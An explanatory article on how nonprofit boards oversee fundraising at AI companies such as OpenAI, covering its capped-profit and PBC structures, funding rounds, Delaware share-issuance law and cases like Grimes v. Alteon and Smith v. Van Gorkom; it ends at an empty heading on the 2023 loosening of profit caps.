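# How nonprofit boards oversee fundraising and major financing decisions at commercial AI companies

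## How can a nonprofit board control a company that raises money from investors?

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems raise billions of dollars from investors who do not get to choose the board. The largest example is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's own directors must serve its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a trust a comparable role.

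A nonprofit board can control a company that raises money from investors because investors can buy the right to share in a company's profits without buying the right to control it. This separation is hardest to maintain during fundraising, since each new investment adds people with money at stake and may commit the company to plans that are hard to reverse.

### Nonprofits and the companies beneath them

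A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who run or fund it. A charity can lose its federal tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code if its earnings go to the private benefit of insiders, although it may pay reasonable salaries. Most American charities are corporations without stock, so nobody can collect a dividend, sell the organisation or vote out its directors as a shareholder. In many charities the directors choose their own successors. The directors, who together form the nonprofit board, therefore govern the charity to serve its purpose rather than to satisfy owners.

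A charity cannot sell shares in itself because a share is a claim on a company's profits and on whatever remains after the company has paid its debts, and a charity may not hand out either. It can accept donations, charge for services, borrow and own a business. If it sets up a for-profit subsidiary, the subsidiary can sell shares, and the investors' money goes into the subsidiary rather than the charity.

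After outsiders invest, a nonprofit can stay in control by keeping a majority of the votes, by holding a special class of shares that alone elects the directors, or by acting as the managing partner of a partnership whose investors have no say in management. OpenAI has used the last two methods.

When a company issues new shares, each existing holder's percentage falls, an effect known as dilution. A simple majority can be lost this way, but a special class of shares with the exclusive right to elect the board keeps that right. In early 2026, for example, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their money went in (the "pre-money" valuation) and committed $122 billion, which made it worth $852 billion afterwards ("post-money"). Someone who owned 26% beforehand and bought nothing would own about 22% once all the money had arrived. Their ordinary votes would count for less, even though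 their shares might well be worth more.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors and officers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to serve their organisation with care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide, by reading the contract, asking questions and taking advice where they lack expertise. Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of their own. Charity lawyers often add a duty of obedience, which means keeping the organisation to its stated purposes and to the law. Some courts and scholars treat obedience as part of loyalty, but either way a charity's directors may not swap its mission for a more profitable one.

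The directors of an ordinary company also owe duties of care and loyalty, but with a different aim. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors manage the company for the long-run benefit of its stockholders. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal interest in the outcome.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has stockholders and names a public benefit in its founding document. Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. It does not specify how much weight each should get. Only stockholders with a large enough holding, and not the intended beneficiaries, can sue under the statute if the directors strike the balance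 badly. A charity has no stockholders, and its main outside enforcer is the state attorney general.

Suppose an investor offers $10 billion on condition that the company releases its next model within six months. An ordinary company's directors would ask mainly whether the price and the deadline serve the stockholders. A PBC's directors would also have to weigh the effect on the public, though they could still accept. The directors of a charity that controls the company would put the mission first, and might reject the offer even if the price were the best available. They might also accept it because they believe a developer without money cannot influence how AI turns out. Their duty to the mission does not determine which choice is right, so it is important that they understand the terms.

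### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company with no need to generate a financial return. Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the first few years. By 2019, OpenAI had received only about $130 million in donations, according to Founded, a business news site.

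By then OpenAI had changed its view of its costs. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the developer has to pay for them before it knows what the model will earn. Loans are a poor fit for this kind of spending because lenders want regular repayment from a predictable income. Investors who buy shares accept the risk of losing all the money they put in, in return for part of the gains.

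OpenAI's costs have since grown far beyond what its founders expected. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites press reports that the company had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments in July 2026, and revenue running at $50 billion a year at the end of September. These compute commitments are long-term contracts to buy or rent computing capacity, so their cost is spread over years and isn't directly comparable with annual revenue. Still, they equal about 13 years of revenue at the September rate. A company in that position has to keep growing, keep raising money, or renegotiate its commitments.

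### OpenAI's three structures

From 2015 to 2019 the laboratory had a simple structure, in which a board governed the nonprofit and the nonprofit employed the researchers. Donors had no shares and no claim on anything the laboratory produced.

In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a new entity under its control, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff there. In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner manages the business and limited partners invest without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The limited partners' agreements put the mission ahead of their financial return. OpenAI called this a capped-profit company because each investor's return was capped at a set multiple of the investment, and the nonprofit would own everything above the cap. The first backers included Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital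 firm Khosla Ventures.

OpenAI's nonprofit had legal control of the company. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) cites a corporate chart, reviewed by *Fortune*, showing that the nonprofit held full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees, Microsoft and venture firms. The venture firms had no board seats, and the board surprised the investors when it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But Mathews also quotes a colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who argued that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft by relying on it for most of its cash and computing power, regardless of the nonprofit's legal rights. Kahn's point applies to any company with this type of structure, because directors who hold every vote may still find it too risky to use them against a supplier or investor the company depends on.

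In December 2024, OpenAI proposed replacing the partnership. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the first proposal would have turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the nonprofit held shares. After protests and legal challenges, OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control as well as a large shareholding.

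The third structure took effect on 28 October 2025, in a recapitalisation that exchanged the old capped interests for ordinary stock. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the stock at that point, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controls the Group through special rights, attached to what OpenAI calls Class N stock, to appoint every director and replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring, says that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that its right to remove them is not exclusive, so someone else may also be able to remove them.

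Overlapping boards and a shared financial interest complicate the Foundation's oversight of the Group. Under the plan at the recapitalisation, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter would also sit on the Group's board, and a second director would leave that board within a year. Most of the people who supervise the company for the charity are therefore also company directors, and they have a different legal duty in that role. The Foundation also now gains when the share price rises, as other stockholders do. Taylor presents this as a strength because a more valuable stake can pay for more philanthropy. But it also gives the charity's directors a financial reason to favour deals that raise the valuation, including ones that a stricter reading of the mission might rule out.

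### The main funding rounds

A funding round is a sale of new shares, or similar interests, to one or more investors at an agreed valuation. OpenAI's rounds are unevenly documented. The company announced Microsoft's first investment in a blog post (OpenAI, 2019), but the later Microsoft figures come largely from litigation. GeekWire reported in May 2026 on testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Musk's lawsuit, which covered a $10 billion investment in 2023 and a cumulative total of $13 billion. Subtracting the first investment and the 2023 investment from that total leaves about $2 billion for the investment in between.

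The 2024 figures come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion in Funds at $157 Billion Value* (2024). OpenAI published the next two totals in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) and in a later post (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $40B in funding, increasing its post-money valuation to $300B* (2025) names more of the 2025 investors. The evidence for November 2026 is thinner. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) relied on an unnamed source and two investors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) took the later total of $15 billion, a CNBC figure, from a social media post.

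| Date | Amount | Main investors | Valuation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft | Not announced | Announcement by OpenAI |
| 2021 | About $2 billion | Microsoft | Not announced | Remainder of the $13 billion total |
| 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft | Not announced | Court proceedings, via GeekWire |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft | $157 billion | Press report, Bloomberg |
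| March 2025 | $40 billion | SoftBank, Microsoft, Coatue, Thrive Capital, Altimeter | $300 billion | Announcement by OpenAI; SiliconANGLE |
| February to March 2026 | $122 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | $852 billion | Announcement by OpenAI |
| November 2026 | $15 billion by 12 November | SoftBank, MGX | $1.25 trillion | Press reports, Reuters and 24/7 Wall St. |

The larger sums are commitments, and the cash did not all arrive at once. Tender offers, in which investors buy existing shares from employees and other shareholders, do not count as rounds because they bring the company no new money.

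### From first talks to closing

A large private investment usually passes through six stages, although they overlap and their order can vary.

Fundraising starts with talks in which executives, sometimes with bankers, ask investors how much they would put in and at what price. These talks aren't binding, but they quickly create expectations. Before that happens, a board can require prior authorisation, which is permission to open or continue negotiations. It can attach a maximum amount, a minimum price or a list of terms it will not accept, and it can ask for reports as the talks go on.

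Those reports matter because the terms of a deal can change during fundraising. In autumn 2026 OpenAI first sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to investors who spoke to Reuters. By the end of October the target had fallen to about $20 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). A week later OpenAI received the first money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A board that had heard only the original plan would have expected a round about 50% larger and a valuation 20% higher.

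The next step is a term sheet, a short summary of the proposed investment. Most of its terms are not binding, but some may be, such as a promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a set period. This is a good time for directors to read the proposal, because they can still change it easily.

The investor then does due diligence, checking the company's accounts, contracts and legal risks, while lawyers draft the full agreements. Directors can use these weeks to get their own advice. OpenAI reports that the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers for the 2025 recapitalisation and approved its terms unanimously.

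Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to authorise the issue of new stock, so the board vote is the formal check on a fundraising deal. The directors can approve the deal, reject it or send it back. At OpenAI today, the directors of OpenAI Group authorise new stock. The Foundation acts separately, through its power over who sits on that board and its veto over certain listed actions. Reuters gives no date for a board vote on the autumn round, and press coverage of fundraising seldom does, so outsiders can usually follow a deal's price more easily than its approval.

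A financing agreement becomes binding when the parties sign it. A board that later withdraws on grounds the contract doesn't allow risks a claim for damages. Directors who want the option to withdraw, for example if a regulator objects, need to have it written into the agreement as a condition before they vote.

Closing is when the money and the shares change hands. It can follow signing by minutes or months, and it can happen in parts. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment and said it expected more investors to join (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion still depended on a stock market listing or a technological milestone. While such conditions remain open, directors can check whether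 the company has met them and decide whether to waive any that the contract allows the company to waive. After part of a deal has closed, the nonprofit board can replace the people who negotiated it, but it cannot simply take the shares back.

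## May executives negotiate with investors before the board authorises it?

Usually they may. Delaware law does not require executives to get the board's permission before they talk to investors, and a chief executive can often negotiate most of a deal alone. But only the board, or someone acting within limits the board has set, can issue shares or make an enforceable promise to issue them. A few clauses in a signed term sheet may also bind the company before the directors have read it.

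These are the default rules for corporations, and a board can tighten them in advance. Limited partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs), which OpenAI used to raise money from 2019 to 2025, mostly set their own rules.

### Exploring interest and negotiating terms

The board's power comes from section 141 of the Delaware Code's corporation law, *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*. Under that section, the board manages the corporation's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Directors who meet a few times a year can't run a company day to day, so they choose executives, instruct them and keep the largest decisions for themselves. Under section 142, the executives' duties are set by the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or a board resolution.

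Neither section mentions talks with investors. Whether executives may hold them depends on their actual authority, meaning the powers the company has given them, expressly or by implication from the job. Raising money is a normal part of a chief executive's work, so unless the bylaws or a resolution forbid it, a chief executive can ask investors whether they are interested, show them forecasts and discuss how much they might pay.

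The same default applies once executives start bargaining over the price, the amount and the investors' rights, because the company has not yet promised anything. The executives still owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and they may not mislead the directors about the talks or hide a personal interest in them.

A board that wants more control can pass a resolution requiring its authorisation before any fundraising talks, or only before those above a certain size. It can also adopt a delegation of authority that lets executives gauge investors' interest but not discuss price. The certificate of incorporation can go further, because section 141 lets it give some of the board's powers to another person or body, such as a parent charity. An executive who breaks one of these rules can be fired, but the investor will already have heard the company's opening price.

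### Signing a term sheet

The binding promises in a term sheet are usually exclusivity and confidentiality. Some term sheets also contain a promise to negotiate in good faith, which Delaware courts will enforce.

Whether those promises bind the company depends on the executive's authority to make them. Even without actual authority, an executive may have apparent authority, which exists when the company's conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the executive can act for it. Such conduct includes appointing someone as chief executive or letting that person sign the term sheets for earlier rounds. The executive's own assurances don't create apparent authority. An investor also can't rely on it if the investor knows about a limit on the executive's powers, or if the promise is so unusual that a sensible investor would ask to see a board resolution.

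A limit that the board keeps private may not protect the company. If the directors resolve that nobody may sign an exclusivity clause without a board vote, and the chief executive signs one anyway, they can discipline the chief executive, but the company may still have to honour the clause. The directors can easily avoid this by telling investors about the limit at the start, or by requiring every term sheet to state that no part of it binds the company until the board approves.

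### Committing the company to issue shares

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which carries special rights such as being paid first if the company is sold. Under section 151 of the Delaware Code, *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, those rights must appear in the certificate of incorporation or in a board resolution. Under section 152, the board decides what the company will accept in exchange for new shares. Section 153 forbids selling shares below their par value, a nominal amount that some companies assign to each share, and allows the certificate to let stockholders set the price instead of the board. A charity that held most of a company's votes could use such a clause to set the price of every financing round.

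Board approval can require the votes of only a few directors. By default, a majority of the directors must be present, and a majority of those present decides. The bylaws can reduce the required attendance to a third, so on a nine-member board three directors could meet and two could approve a share sale. The board can also delegate the decision to a committee. It can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing.

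The board's role extends to promises about future shares, as the Delaware Supreme Court made clear in *Grimes v. Alteon Inc* (2002). Charles Grimes and his wife owned about 9.9% of Alteon, a drug company, and he worried that a new share sale would dilute their stake. According to Grimes, the chief executive promised him 10% of the next private offering, and Grimes promised to buy it. Nobody wrote the agreement down, and the board never approved it. Alteon then sold the shares to other investors, its stock rose from $3 to more than $5, and Grimes sued.

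The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Grimes even assuming his account was true. An agreement that obliges a corporation to issue stock, conditionally or not, needs both board approval and a written document. The judges reasoned that the promise to Grimes would have left the board with only 90% of the offering to sell to anyone else, which might have put off investors who wanted all of it. Reserving 10% for Grimes might have been a good business decision, but only the board had the authority to make it.

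The judges also remarked that directors could not delegate the approval of a stock sale to the company's officers. Section 152 of the Delaware Code now permits limited delegation. A board resolution can let someone else issue shares, though not to themselves, if it fixes a maximum number, a time period and a minimum price. For example, a board could authorise its chief executive to sell up to 10 million shares within 90 days for at least $500 each. The chief executive could then complete a $5 billion sale at the minimum price without another vote. If the board passes such a resolution before talks begin, it gives prior authorisation and final approval at the same time.

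Investors may also ask for a contractual say over the company's later decisions. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a corporation make contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite the board's general power to manage. In such a contract, the corporation can promise not to take certain steps without an investor's consent. For a nonprofit board, this clause can matter more than the price, since it may restrict what the company can do for the mission long after the investor's money is spent.

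Shares issued without proper approval may be worthless, as in *Staar Surgical Co. v. Waggoner* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1991). In December 1987, STAAR was short of money, and its bank wanted the chief executive, Thomas Waggoner, to guarantee its debts personally. Waggoner asked for voting control in return. The directors discussed this by telephone for about 25 minutes. The minutes recorded a resolution creating convertible preferred stock for Waggoner, but the trial court found that the board had never formally adopted it and that only Waggoner had signed the minutes. STAAR issued the preferred shares the next day, and in January 1988 Waggoner converted some of them into two million ordinary shares.

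One evening in August 1989, another director found Waggoner meeting with representatives of a company called Chiron in STAAR's offices, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Waggoner v. Laster*, an earlier ruling in the same dispute. The board met the next day to consider removing him. Before the directors could vote, Waggoner used the special voting rights of his remaining preferred shares to remove them and appointed himself and his wife to a smaller board. The couple then claimed to approve a transaction with Chiron.

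The courts held that the special voting rights were invalid. A trial judge nevertheless let Waggoner keep the two million ordinary shares as fair payment for the guarantee. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision because the shares were void. Legally, they had never existed, so a court could not uphold them on grounds of fairness.

Delaware later softened this rule. Since 2014, a board has been able to ratify defective stock, and the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, has been able to validate it. Corporate lawyers Bigler and Tillman observe that practitioners who review a Delaware company's stock records often find missing steps or procedural defects. An investor about to pay billions of dollars therefore has its own reasons to ask for proof of the board's vote.

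### How the rules differ for partnerships and LLCs

A limited partnership or LLC sells interests rather than stock, so sections 152 and 153 do not apply to it. Delaware lets the owners settle most questions of authority in a partnership agreement or LLC operating agreement. A general partner can sign contracts for a limited partnership, and an LLC's members manage it together unless their agreement appoints a manager. Neither entity has to have a board, and no statute requires a board resolution before it sells an interest to an investor.

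During OpenAI's capped-profit years, an executive's power to promise an investor an interest in its limited partnership or LLC depended on OpenAI's private agreements and the nonprofit board's instructions. The rule in *Grimes* did not directly apply. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the nonprofit was the sole owner of OpenAI GP, which was the general partner of the limited partnership and the manager of the LLC in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit board could control both businesses through OpenAI GP.

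The nonprofit's tax returns described some of these terms. According to Aprill and colleagues, the partnership had to put charitable purposes first and contract with the nonprofit at arm's length or on terms better for the nonprofit. The nonprofit also reported that it had no written joint venture policy covering the partnership. The terms restricted which deals OpenAI could make but did not specify when the board had to be told about a deal.

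### What OpenAI's own documents required

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the nonprofit's bylaws as of 4 January 2016. The bylaws made the president the chief executive, with general control of the business "subject to control of the Board" and the usual management powers of a corporation's president. This wording supports an implied power to open talks with investors.

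The bylaws were stricter about contracts, requiring the board, or someone to whom it had delegated the power, to authorise every contract made for the nonprofit. This clause would stop a president without delegated power from signing an exclusivity agreement for the nonprofit. It would restrict the president much less if the board had already delegated a broad power to sign. It also covered only the nonprofit's own contracts, and investors would later sign theirs with its subsidiaries.

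The rules for meetings let the board act quickly. The bylaws allowed up to seven directors. A majority of those in office formed a quorum and a majority of those present could decide, so three votes could be enough on a full board. The president or any two directors could call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice by telephone or email. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but not the subject. Directors could act without a meeting only if all of them consented in writing, so any one director could force a discussion by withholding consent.

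These bylaws date from before OpenAI had any investors. They contained no rule on negotiating with investors, did not require the president to report on talks in progress, and set no sum above which the full board had to vote. Directors had a right to inspect the nonprofit's books and records, but these would reveal little about unrecorded conversations.

A later document shows how much the capped-profit structure left to the manager. Aestas, LLC was a Delaware company in the OpenAI group whose members included employees. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) opens by putting OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, as the partnership's agreements did. It names OpenAI GP as the manager and gives it control of tender offers, including how many units can be sold, when, at what price, and who can buy and sell them. The tender offer clause does not mention a vote by the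 nonprofit board.

Sam Altman, as chief executive of OpenAI GP, signed the agreement for the manager and, under a power of attorney that OpenAI GP held, for the members. The board may have approved the agreement beforehand, so his signature doesn't show that he acted without it. The published excerpt leaves out the clauses on the manager's general powers, and OpenAI GP's internal rules could have required a board vote. But an investor who read only the tender offer clause would have had good reason to think Altman could settle the terms.

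### Worked example: a $5 billion term sheet

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company, a Delaware corporation, signs a term sheet for a $5 billion investment and tells the board 20 days later. The term sheet includes a binding promise not to negotiate with anyone else for 60 days. The company has no rule on fundraising talks, and the chief executive signed the term sheets for its two previous rounds.

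| Step | Is it valid? | Does it bind the company? | What can the board still do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the investor | Yes | No | End them, set limits or appoint another negotiator |
| The price and the $5 billion amount | Yes, as a proposal | No | Reject them or make a counter-offer |
| 60 days' exclusivity | Probably | Probably | Refuse this deal, but wait to approach other investors |
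| A separate promise to issue the shares | No, without written board approval | No | Refuse to issue them |
| Shares issued without board approval | No | No, unless the board ratifies them or a court validates them | Refuse to ratify them |

The law is least certain on exclusivity. The company could argue from *Grimes* that the board decides who may invest, so the chief executive had no power to narrow the choice. The investor could answer that exclusivity is a routine promise, that the chief executive had signed similar term sheets before, and that the clause doesn't oblige the company to issue any shares. The investor's argument looks stronger, since the judges in *Grimes* limited their ruling to an agreement that did require the company to issue stock.

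The board can therefore refuse the $5 billion, but it may have to wait another 40 days to look for a replacement. If the company had 100 days of cash when the chief executive signed, it will have only 40 days' worth left when it can approach other investors. Directors who dislike the terms might accept them anyway because the alternative is running out of money.

Directors should also respond promptly. If they learn about the term sheet and let the talks continue without objecting, the investor can argue that the board accepted the exclusivity clause by its conduct. A written reply that the board has approved nothing would weaken that argument.

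If a nonprofit controls the company, the nonprofit's directors do not automatically get a vote on the negotiations or the deal. They need a separate right to approve the deal or even to be told about it.

### Two chief executives who ran a sale alone

Two Delaware cases show how a board can lose control of a deal while keeping its legal right to refuse. Both involved the sale of a whole company, but the chief executives' methods would work just as well in fundraising.

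The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) concerned Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In the summer of 1980, its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was approaching retirement, began to think about selling the company. Its latest five-year forecast had not listed a sale among its options. Van Gorkom had no valuation of the company, and chose a price of $55 a share from rough calculations of how much debt a buyer could repay from its cash flow. He asked the controller to test the figures without explaining why, and did not consult the board.

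On Saturday 13 September, Van Gorkom visited Jay Pritzker, a takeover investor, and proposed $55 a share. Pritzker said $50 would be more attractive, and neither man suggested more than $55. By Thursday, Pritzker's lawyer was drafting the merger documents, and Pritzker wanted the board's answer by Sunday evening. On Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day without telling most of the people invited what it was about.

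The senior managers heard about the proposal an hour before the board did, and nearly all of them opposed it. The finance chief thought the price was too low. Van Gorkom still presented it to the directors, in a 20-minute talk with no written summary. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. He did not tell them how he had arrived at $55 or that he had suggested it himself. A lawyer he had hired the day before warned they might be sued if they rejected the offer. After about two hours they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

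The directors tried to regain some control in October by approving amendments that would let Trans Union look for better offers. They had not seen the text, and the final version seriously limited the company's freedom to withdraw from Pritzker's deal. General Electric's credit company was interested in bidding but would not make an offer unless Trans Union first cancelled the agreement, and Pritzker refused to release Trans Union from it.

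The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from executives, but the judges did not think a short talk about an unread agreement counted as a report. They also faulted the directors for approving the deal without finding out what part Van Gorkom had played in setting the price. The ruling did not establish that a chief executive needs permission to approach a buyer.

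Directors today are much less likely to have to pay for such a mistake. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* explains that Delaware soon changed its law to let companies protect directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most companies now do. The casebook also says a Delaware court would be unlikely to hold directors liable on the same facts today. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a board can lose its influence than of whether its directors will be held liable.

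At the publisher Macmillan, the board had more time but still depended on its chief executive for information. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989) describes how Edward Evans, the chairman and chief executive, and other managers spent about a year on a restructuring that would have given them majority control of part of the company. When an outside investor, the Bass Group, bought a large shareholding, management gave the directors a false and damaging account of the group's past conduct, and the board relied on it completely.

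The board eventually formed a special committee to examine the restructuring independently. Evans chose its members, and the committee had no power to negotiate. The managers did not tell the committee that its financial advisers had already spent more than 500 hours working with them on the plan.

The company later held an auction between the publisher Robert Maxwell and the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR). Evans told KKR about Maxwell's bid without the board's knowledge. The board then gave KKR an option to buy some of Macmillan's assets, which effectively ended the auction. The Los Angeles Times' *Macmillan Suitor Gets 2nd Try* reported that Maxwell had complained of favouritism because the board accepted KKR's offer of $90.05 a share over his $90.25. The Delaware Supreme Court blocked the option, finding that several people had breached their duties of loyalty and care and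 that the supposedly independent directors had provided no serious oversight.

### Should the board have to agree first?

These cases support prior authorisation for three reasons. The first is that a deal can gain momentum before the board is involved. Van Gorkom signed the agreement seven days after first meeting Pritzker, and by the time the directors heard about the deal, they faced a deadline, a draft contract and a warning about lawsuits. If they had discussed a sale before he visited Pritzker, they could have asked for a valuation without this pressure.

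Another is anchoring, the tendency of the first number in a negotiation to influence every later one. Van Gorkom's $55 was never a considered estimate of Trans Union's value, yet the board discussed whether it was fair when it could have asked what the highest available price was. In fundraising, the anchor might be a valuation or a promise about how quickly the company will release products. A nonprofit board may care more about the promise, which will be harder to withdraw once the investor has planned around it.

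The third reason is exclusivity, which can leave a board with no alternative to compare the deal with and so make its right to reject the deal less useful. Trans Union's directors had this problem when General Electric's credit company declined to bid.

Executives can reply that they need to move fast. Investors may withdraw if the board must meet before every conversation, and the terms can change while the company waits for a meeting. In OpenAI's autumn 2026 round, the terms changed so much that a narrow authorisation from the start of the talks would soon have been out of date. But bylaws like OpenAI's from 2016 let a board meet within two days, and the board can authorise a range of prices. The need for speed is a better argument against requiring board approval for every conversation than against requiring a vote before the company accepts exclusivity.

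Another worry is that news of a company's need for money will leak, which can weaken its bargaining position and unsettle its staff. The risk grows with the number of people who know. But directors have a duty to keep such information confidential, and excluding them doesn't guarantee secrecy. At Macmillan, the chief executive himself passed one bidder's offer to another.

A harder objection is that a board can become too involved. Directors who have set the price and approved each concession may find it hard to judge the finished deal impartially, because rejecting it would mean admitting that their plan had failed. They also can't set sensible limits until someone has found out what investors will offer. This is a good reason to let executives explore interest freely, but a weaker reason to let them sign a binding clause alone, since by then they know roughly what the terms are and the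 board can consider them while it still has other choices.

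## What limits did the capped-profit structure put on investors, and why were they removed?

Investors in OpenAI's capped-profit company accepted a cap on their returns and had no vote on how executives ran the business. OpenAI removed the caps in its October 2025 recapitalisation, arguing that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. By then it had taken investments whose terms depended on a new structure, so the nonprofit's directors would have put billions of dollars at risk by keeping the old one.

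### How the caps worked

In 2019, OpenAI capped returns for first-round investors at 100 times the money they invested. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before it reached the cap and the nonprofit's claim began.

The 100-times cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as its progress made the investment less risky. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects public statements on the subject, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors.

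A profit cap may never take effect if it is high enough. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk faced questions about his earlier testimony that capped profits were compatible with OpenAI's promise to remain a nonprofit. He replied, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune, 2026).

Investors also had few ways to demand a return. They had no voting rights over management decisions, according to Fortune (2025). Their paperwork opened with a warning, reproduced by Aprill and colleagues, that the general partner's duties to the mission and to OpenAI's charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The general partner could reinvest all the company's cash in research and pay investors nothing. The agreement for the LLC in which Microsoft held its stake advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

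Under these terms, investors could not insist on a payout, but they could still ask for better terms the next time OpenAI needed money.

### Worked example: $10 million in the first round

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and receives 1% of the profits OpenAI pays out, up to the 100-times cap. The 1% is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Moderate success | Extraordinary success |
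|---|---|---|
| Total profits paid out | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| 1% of the total | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Investor receives | $200 million (20 times) | $1 billion (100 times) |
| Excess that goes to the nonprofit | Nothing | $4 billion |

In the moderate case, the investor does as well as an ordinary shareholder would, because the cap takes effect only once OpenAI has paid out $100 billion in total. The nonprofit's claim on the excess would therefore have value only if OpenAI were extraordinarily successful. OpenAI presented it that way in 2019, saying it expected success to create far more value than it would owe to investors and employees.

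### The order of payment

The nonprofit also had to wait for most of its money. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes a "waterfall", in which profits go to one group until it has received its due, then to the next. Early investors and employees came first, followed by Microsoft and finally the nonprofit. The technology writer M.G. Siegler writes that Microsoft was entitled to 75% of profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that. Both are secondary accounts.

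*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing from Musk's lawsuit in which his lawyers describe the terms OpenAI agreed with Microsoft in 2023. Under those terms, Microsoft would receive 49% of profits and the nonprofit 2% until all outside investors had received their capped returns, totaling $261 billion.

According to the filing, Microsoft's returns were capped at 20 times its first $1 billion, six times the next $2 billion and initially six times the $10 billion it invested in 2023, for a total of $92 billion. The filing is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's own planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, contained the same total.

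If the 2% rate had applied throughout, the nonprofit would have received only about $5 billion by the time investors had collected their $261 billion. After that, it would have owned everything. The nonprofit also had its own capped stake, which it received in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the new company. OpenAI's lawyers described this exchange in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter of 15 May to California's attorney general, and wrote that the board had commissioned an independent valuation of the assets. It is unclear whether the 2% was the income from the capped stake.

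### Which directors could vote

In 2019 OpenAI announced two restrictions on directors with a financial stake in the partnership. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors and employees. On the eight-member board of March 2019, at most three directors could have held stakes, leaving at least five to vote on these decisions.

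The rule dealt with a conflict of interest. Raising a cap takes money from the nonprofit and gives it to an investor, so a director who is also an investor would gain by voting for it.

But the rule as OpenAI described it had gaps. Someone had to recognise a possible conflict before the voting restriction applied, and OpenAI did not specify who in its announcement. It also referred only to stakes in the partnership, without explaining whether an investment by a director's charitable foundation counted. Board member Reid Hoffman's foundation was among the first investors. The rule also could not protect directors from financial pressure on the company. A director with no money in OpenAI might still accept an investor's terms because the company would otherwise run short of cash.

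### The reported loosening of the caps in 2023

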